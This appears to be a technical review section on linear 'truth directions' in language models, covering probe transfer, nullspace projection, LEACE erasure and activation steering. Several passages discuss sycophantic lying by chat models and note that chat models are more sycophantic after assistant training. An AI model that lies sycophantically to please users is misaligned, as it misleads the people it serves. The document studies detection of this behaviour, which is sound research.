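
### Before and after assistant training

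*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also compares chat models with their base models. In the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. By the straight-line rule, the correlation between the probes' scores and the sycophancy labels fell from about 0.43 to about 0.21 and 0.16.

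The researchers suggest that assistant training moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods in activation space, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Both changes appear after assistant training, but the comparison does not show that the change in geometry causes the behaviour. In two Qwen models, the change in geometry appeared only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights. A stronger penalty moves the direction found by logistic regression towards the difference of means, so the effect may depend on which kind of direction a researcher measures.

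### Removing a direction

Transfer tests show which domains share a usable direction. To look for further directions, researchers remove the one they have found and train again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method of this kind, iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier for the property and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (w · x)w, so that this classifier gives all of them the same score.
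3. Train a new classifier on the changed activations, and repeat until none does better than chance.

Each new direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word vectors, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3% at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span gender in these vectors.

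That conclusion doesn't follow. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment but removed only the difference between the class means. This single projection achieved what took the iterative method 10 to 15 projections.

The earlier toy example shows how iteration can split one signal. Truth adds (1, 0), an unrelated feature adds (1, 1), and logistic regression finds the reading direction (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves part of truth's encoding direction in place. The activations then vary only along (1, 1), but truth still moves them half as far as the other feature does, so a second probe has an AUROC of 0.75. The researcher now has two perpendicular "truth directions", although truth has only one encoding direction.

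Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that removal is complete if and only if the classes have the same mean activation. Complete removal means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean. If all the means coincide, the classifier can do no better than give every activation the same answer.

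Many linear maps make the means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least. It first rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, then projects out the direction that correlates with the label, and finally undoes the rescaling. With a true/false label, mean activation μ and difference of means d, the three steps combine into

x′ = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · d)] d, where w = Σ⁻¹d.

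LEACE measures truth along w, the reading direction of linear discriminant analysis, but subtracts it along d. In the toy example, it measures along (1, −1) and subtracts along (1, 0), which removes truth completely and leaves the other feature intact.

Belrose and colleagues needed to eliminate 17 dimensions to remove information about 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of iterative projection eliminated 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance.

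Even when true and false statements have equal means, information about the label can remain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the label, and that a linear score may have an AUROC other than 0.5. For example, suppose every false statement scores 0, while two thirds of the true ones score −1 and the rest score 2. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is one third.

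Iterative projection has another weakness when features are correlated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier may give weight to a correlated feature even if the intended one is enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the correlated feature helps widen the gap between the classes for the examples closest to the decision boundary. Removing the classifier's direction then mixes the two features, and later rounds can't undo this mixing. Successive truth directions may therefore increasingly reflect text probability or obedience.

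### General, shared and narrow directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses both methods to look for truth directions that range from general to domain-specific. Its stratified version of iterative projection first trains probes on all domains together, removing each probe's direction before training the next. It then does the same for smaller groups of domains, and finally for each domain alone.

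Joint training produced five mutually orthogonal directions, all with high accuracy across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The researchers then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements. The number removed at these stages differs between the main text and the appendix, so it does not establish how many shared directions the model has. Most of the remaining single-domain directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

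This is good evidence that narrow directions exist, but some of them may reflect how the researchers made the dataset. Gemini made some of the false statements by adding "not" or "no". If a quarter of the false statements contained a negation and none of the true ones did, a negation detector would have an AUROC of 0.625 in each of the four domains that Gemini wrote. Negation is therefore far too weak a cue to explain the near-perfect probes, but it could supply a direction that several domains share after the stronger ones are gone. The researchers acknowledge that generated statements may contain such cues.

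The researchers studied directions of intermediate generality by using LEACE to erase one truth type and then training new probes. Performance on the erased type fell to chance. Probes for the other types stayed accurate in their own domains and transferred to some domains but not others. The researchers then fitted a model that explains these patterns using subspaces that different groups of domains share. The model assigned the most weight to groups of three to six domains.

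Erasure can create this kind of sharing, though. Suppose true and false statements differ by v + e_A in domain A, v + e_B in domain B and v + e_C in domain C. All four vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the noise is equal in every direction. The model then has one general direction, v, and one narrow direction per domain. LEACE fitted to domain A removes everything along v + e_A, which leaves these differences:

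- nothing in A;
- v/2 − e_A/2 + e_B in B;
- v/2 − e_A/2 + e_C in C.

B and C still share v/2 − e_A/2, so probes transfer between them while A is at chance. Under the fitted model, this transfer would come from a subspace that belongs to B and C but not A, although no such subspace existed before the erasure. If the strength of v also differed between domains, the remaining transfer would be uneven. The erasure results are therefore consistent with a spectrum of shared directions but don't show that one exists.

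### How many truth directions are there?

Five orthogonal directions that all predict truth rule out a unique reading direction but, like Roger's twenty probes, not a unique encoding direction.

The LEACE results are more informative about encoding. If the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements pointed the same way in every domain, erasing it in one domain would erase it in all of them. Erasing it in one domain did not erase it in all the others, so its direction must vary between domains. But this difference also reflects features correlated with truth, so it could vary even if truth had one fixed direction. Researchers can't distinguish that possibility from several separate truth directions unless they also measure or balance the correlated features.

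The joint direction could be a sum of narrow ones, as could the direction found by the earlier probe trained on 41 datasets. For example, if three domains encode truth along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a probe along (1, 1, 1) works in all three. The five truth types don't have separate directions like these, because a probe trained on one transfers to the others. Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying might, since the joint probe did well on them only after training on examples of both. The researchers suggest that universal directions may be superpositions of narrow ones, partly because the narrow ones were more effective for steering the model.

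The three-domain example would have no second general direction, because any direction perpendicular to (1, 1, 1) has entries that add up to zero and so can't give true statements a higher score in all three domains. Finding five general directions therefore rules out the simplest version of this explanation. It doesn't rule out a version where each domain spreads its truth signal over many coordinates, because iterative projection could then combine a different part of each signal in every round. Training on all domains except sycophancy, then testing on sycophancy, would better distinguish a general feature from a sum of narrow ones.

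### A general factor depends on what goes into it

Psychologists have a similar difficulty with the bifactor model, although this comparison is an inference and does not come from the probing literature. In a bifactor model, every observed variable loads on one general factor and on a specific factor for its group. For instance, an arithmetic test might depend on general intelligence and numerical ability. The general factor resembles the jointly trained truth direction, and the specific factors resemble the directions that remain for each domain.

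Both methods also separate their components by convention. *Calibrating the Test of Relational Reasoning* notes that researchers must make the factors uncorrelated to estimate such a model, and that this severely restricts what the factors mean. Stratified projection likewise makes its directions perpendicular, whether or not the language model encodes the features that way.

*On the Meaning of the “P Factor” in Symmetrical Bifactor Models* (Heinrich, Geiser and colleagues, 2021) examines the general factor that many researchers use to explain why mental disorders occur together. In one study, the specific factor for thought disorders had a negative estimated variance, and the researchers dropped it. The supposedly general factor then correlated at 0.997 with an ordinary thought-disorder factor, because the symptoms that loaded on no other factor determined its meaning.

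According to Heinrich and colleagues, a general factor has a clear meaning only if the domains are interchangeable, like friends picked at random to rate the same person's mood. Interchangeable domains should correlate about equally with one another, but in that study the correlations between domains ranged from 0.33 to 0.85. The truth datasets differ even more. Transfer between them ranges from an AUROC of 0.99, for a probe trained on definitional statements and tested on empirical ones, to about 0.28, for a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying and tested on the truth types.

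The choice of domains then affects the general direction, even when the model stays the same. Suppose ordinary falsehoods differ from truths along (1, 0) and sycophantic lies differ from honest replies along (0, 1). If a quarter of the examples come from sycophancy data, as they would if researchers pooled all ten datasets, the joint difference of means points 18 degrees away from (1, 0). If half do, the angle is 45 degrees.

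Research on intelligence gives some reason for optimism. Beier, Kell and Lang (2019), in *Commenting on the “Great Debate”*, agree that the inputs to a factor analysis largely determine its results. But they report that general factors from different large test batteries can correlate at close to 1, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* makes the same point about diverse sets of tests. Probe researchers could run a similar test by training two joint probes, one on each of two separate collections of domains, and comparing their scores on a third collection. Close agreement would show that the general direction doesn't depend much on the choice of domains, but it wouldn't show that the direction represents truth.

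Heinrich and colleagues recommend choosing one reference domain in advance and using it to define the general factor. Specific factors capture whatever the reference domain doesn't predict in the other domains. For truth, a researcher could choose simple empirical statements, fit a direction to them, and measure what fiction, ethics and sycophancy add. That direction would keep the same meaning when other researchers added new domains, but it would also include every feature that correlates with truth in the empirical statements.

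## Whether changing activations can single out one direction

A probe only reads activations, but a researcher can also change them by adding a vector partway through the model and letting the later layers run. Many directions predict truth, as Roger's twenty perpendicular probes did. If adding a vector changed which statements the model treats as true for only one of these directions, that would be a good reason to call it the truth direction.

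Adding a small vector v to the activations changes an output, such as the model's verdict on a statement, by about q · v, where q lists how much the output changes per unit of each coordinate. Many vectors give the same q · v. In the example with truth along (1, 0) and agreement along (0, 1), suppose the verdict depends only on the first coordinate, so q = (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 0.6) then change the verdict equally. The second also raises agreement by 0.6, but a researcher who measures only the verdict won't see this.

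### Pushing false statements towards true

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two statements about Spanish translations, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. At the end of the third statement, they added a probe's direction to the activations if the statement was false and subtracted it if it was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. The table gives the effect on false statements, where 1 means that the model labelled them TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true statements.

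| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

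The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, so the intervention distinguishes between directions with similar accuracy. But part of the gap in the intervention's effects comes from the scaling. The scaled push for logistic regression is the projection of the difference of means onto the probe's direction, so if the cosine between the two is 0.3, the push is only 30% as long as the difference of means.

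The table also contains evidence that a strong effect can come from something other than truth. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the 13B probe more accurate on translations but lowered its effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Mixing the two datasets cancels the part of the difference of means that reverses between them. If effects are additive, that part accounted for 0.45 of the original 0.71. A direction that reverses between "larger than" and "smaller than" can't be truth in general. The strong effect of the likely-text direction is similar evidence.

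Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA-7B as it answered TruthfulQA questions. They trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens, and shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes along a chosen direction. On a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, the model scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 33.4% with directions from contrast-consistent search, 34.8% with probe weights and 42.3% with the difference of means. They tuned the steering strength for each kind of direction, so the lengths of the vectors don't explain this ranking.

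The ranking makes sense if probe weights are directions for reading a feature. In the earlier example with truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature along (1, 1), logistic regression returned (1, −1). Adding that vector raises truth by two units and lowers the unrelated feature by one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, in general, probe weights and vectors added to activations transform differently when the coordinates change. Using one as the other therefore assumes a particular way of measuring angles.

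TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, so a direction for doubting popular claims could also have raised the score. But the same change to the activations raised accuracy on MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%, on a set of trivia questions by 1.5 points, and on a set of search questions by 4.7 points. GPT-4 wrote the false answers in the trivia and search sets, so a change that made GPT-4's style less probable could have raised those two scores.

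### What a change in the output rules out

Steering experiments usually include a random direction of the same length as a control. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a direction for correctness changed Qwen2-7B's results by 9.1 percentage points, whereas random and perpendicular directions changed them by less than one. This shows that the size of the push alone doesn't explain the effect, but directions for other meaningful features might still produce it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered models towards particular tasks. In Qwen, a random direction had an effect of 0.175 and the intended one 0.544, but three structured comparison directions had effects above 0.6. When the researchers swapped the output labels, the steering effect did not swap with them, so part of it was tied to a particular word. Steering that makes a model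 write "TRUE" could also be partly tied to that word.

Reversing a direction and deleting it test different claims. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing either way along a correctness direction had much the same effect, whereas pushing opposite ways along a truth axis should have opposite effects. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that pushing along an agreement direction flipped models' replies, but deleting it left them unchanged. The models may encode agreement redundantly, in which case one direction is enough to flip a reply but no single direction is necessary to produce it.

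*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a push can also change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Truth changes only the first, which later layers ignore, and the output depends only on the second. A false statement lies at (−1, 0) and a true one at (1, 0). If a researcher replaces the false statement's component along (1, 1) with the true one's, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the output changes. Replacing the whole activation with the true statement's would have no effect. The difference of means avoids this particular problem because it contains only changes that occur between true and false statements. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that even checking the size of an effect doesn't establish that the direction belongs to the intended variable.

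### The causal inner product

Comparing changes to activations by length or angle requires an inner product, which defines both. Training doesn't determine which one to use, because an invertible change of coordinates can alter lengths and angles while leaving every prediction the same. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) choose one by assuming that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular. They call it a causal inner product.

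Here a concept is a property of the next word, such as its gender. The difference between a model's output vectors for "queen" and "king" gives a direction for reading gender from the model's activations, because it determines how much more likely the model is to predict one word than the other in a given context. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe might use signs of French to predict "male", but a direction built from word pairs would not.

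Write γ for the output vector of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, and γ_W for the reading direction of concept W. If freely varying concepts are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, one suitable inner product is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

and the push that changes W alone is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. The concepts can still be correlated in ordinary text. In an activation space with d dimensions, these assumptions leave d numbers in the inner product undetermined, and Park and colleagues simply set them all to 1. Other values would change the lengths of the basic concepts' pushes but not their directions.

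They tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts. After "Long live the", changing the activations to shift gender made "queen" the most probable next word instead of "king". In similar contexts, the same change left the model's preference between "king" and "King" unchanged.

The method is hard to apply to truth. The pair "true" and "false" would give a direction for the verdict a model is about to write, and a pair such as "France" and "Italy" differs in truth only in a particular context. The theory also covers only the final activations, whereas most truth probes use activations from the middle layers. The perpendicularity that Park and colleagues observed is not strong evidence for their geometry, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern almost everywhere, including where it should be absent.

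### Pushes that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a push's effects can't identify its direction. Let J be the matrix that describes how the scores of all possible next tokens respond to each coordinate of the activation. A push v with strength α changes those scores by about αJv. If later layers ignore some direction v₀ to first order, then Jv₀ = 0 and

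J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

Because Jv₀ = 0, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves its effect unchanged. The directions that have no effect form the null space of J. Testing more prompts helps distinguish v from these alternatives only if Jv₀ is nonzero on some of them.

The argument requires at least one direction to which J doesn't respond. A model has more tokens than coordinates, so J could respond to every direction, however weakly. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from activations on 200 prompts. Those activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, but 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 dimensions in any model. Changing an activation along a direction in which they don't vary may still affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions without variation are the same as those with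 no effect on the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For truthfulness, v was the average difference in activation between requests for accurate summaries and requests for plausible inventions. They compared v with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, and with a second vector that followed the direction of greatest variance. Classifiers scored the outputs. The table gives the size of Cohen's d, which is the difference between average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

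| Trait and model | v against v plus a random vector | Cosine of v and the second vector | v against the second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.09 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.10 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness, Llama | 0.19 | −0.33 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness, Qwen | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

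Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but the values of d compare steered outputs only with other steered outputs, so two vectors that did nothing would also look equivalent. For the traits themselves, they show the effect of v alone only as curves in a plot.

The truthfulness vector v moved the next-token scores by a distance of 206 in Llama and 113 in Qwen. Adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length moved them a further 121 in Llama and 118 in Qwen. If the random vectors had not affected later layers, this further movement would have been close to zero.

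Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Replacing v makes a change about √2 times as long as adding to it does, so if a model responded equally to every direction, the ratio of the score change from adding to the score change from replacing would be about 0.71. In Qwen, the ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73.

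The random vectors in the trait tests had length 1, so those results depend on how long v was. If v had length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by only 11 degrees, so similar outputs would be unsurprising.

The two sentiment vectors in Llama, with a cosine of −0.54, are harder to dismiss this way. Suppose they have equal length and differ only in a part that later layers ignore. If the part those layers use makes up a share a² of each vector's squared length, the cosine can't be lower than 2a² − 1, the same formula as Guttman's for factor scores. So a² is at most 0.23. The share could be that small, but it's also possible that neither vector changed sentiment much. Comparing the steered outputs with unsteered ones, and then reversing each vector, would help distinguish these explanations.

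In another test, adding a random vector produced differences of about 0.7 (Cohen's d) for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute them to the higher variance of the classifiers' scores on these traits. However, Cohen's d divides the difference in averages by the standard deviation, so higher variance should lower d for the same difference.

The experiments therefore give the argument little support, although it remains valid wherever an ignored direction exists. The ambiguity is harmless when the vector is used only to change the output, but it matters when the same vector is used as a probe, because v + v₀ also responds to anything that varies along v₀. Choosing the shortest equivalent vector would give a unique answer, but which vector is shortest depends on the choice of inner product.

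### General and narrow directions as pushes

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests whether its general and domain-specific directions affect factual answers. The researchers extracted these directions by repeatedly training probes and removing the directions the probes found. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. The score was the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

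The domain-specific directions raised the score by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 1.05 and 0.93. The changes grew to about +0.10 and −0.11 where the correct answer was already much more probable, and were minimal where the wrong answer was more probable. Steering therefore adjusted the model's confidence and rarely corrected its mistakes. The effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one.

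The researchers suggest that the questions resemble the factual data used to find most of the narrow directions, whereas the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The sycophancy direction lowered the score even more than the general one, which supports this explanation. They also suggest that perhaps only the narrow directions influence the output.

That second suggestion goes further than the results support. The general direction had a larger average effect than the narrow ones, but with the wrong sign. To first order, reversing the push would have raised the score by 0.07, so later layers respond to something along that direction. The directions are also probe weights, and a probe that works in every domain may have to cancel more unrelated features than a narrow one. Pushing along its weights would then disturb more of those features. Repeating the experiment with the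 matching encoding directions would test this explanation.

### Measuring more than one output

An intervention can rule out a direction that predicts truth but has no effect on the output. To rule out one that changes both truth and agreement, a researcher has to measure a separate output for each. For example, the researcher could ask the model whether a statement is true and, separately, whether the user believes it. Moving activations along the direction that encodes truth should change the first answer but not the second.

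With four features, this gives three conditions: the push must not change the outputs for text probability, agreement or sentiment. Suppose the data have already determined the four-dimensional subspace that contains the encoding directions. The three conditions then leave one direction within it, provided that the outputs respond to the features in sufficiently different ways. Restricting the push to this subspace also rules out adding a vector from outside it that has no effect on the outputs. The three conditions are known zeros like Jöreskog's, and the wording of the questions can justify them.

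But the effects assumed to be zero may not be zero. Suppose the model tends to assume that users are right, and its answer about the user's belief rises by 0.3 for each unit of truth as well as by 1 for each unit of agreement. The push that leaves this answer unchanged is then (1, −0.3) in truth and agreement, which is 17 degrees away from the truth direction. Perfect aliasing is also a problem here, because if truth and wide acceptance never differ in the data, the subspace contains only their combined direction, and a push along it changes both.
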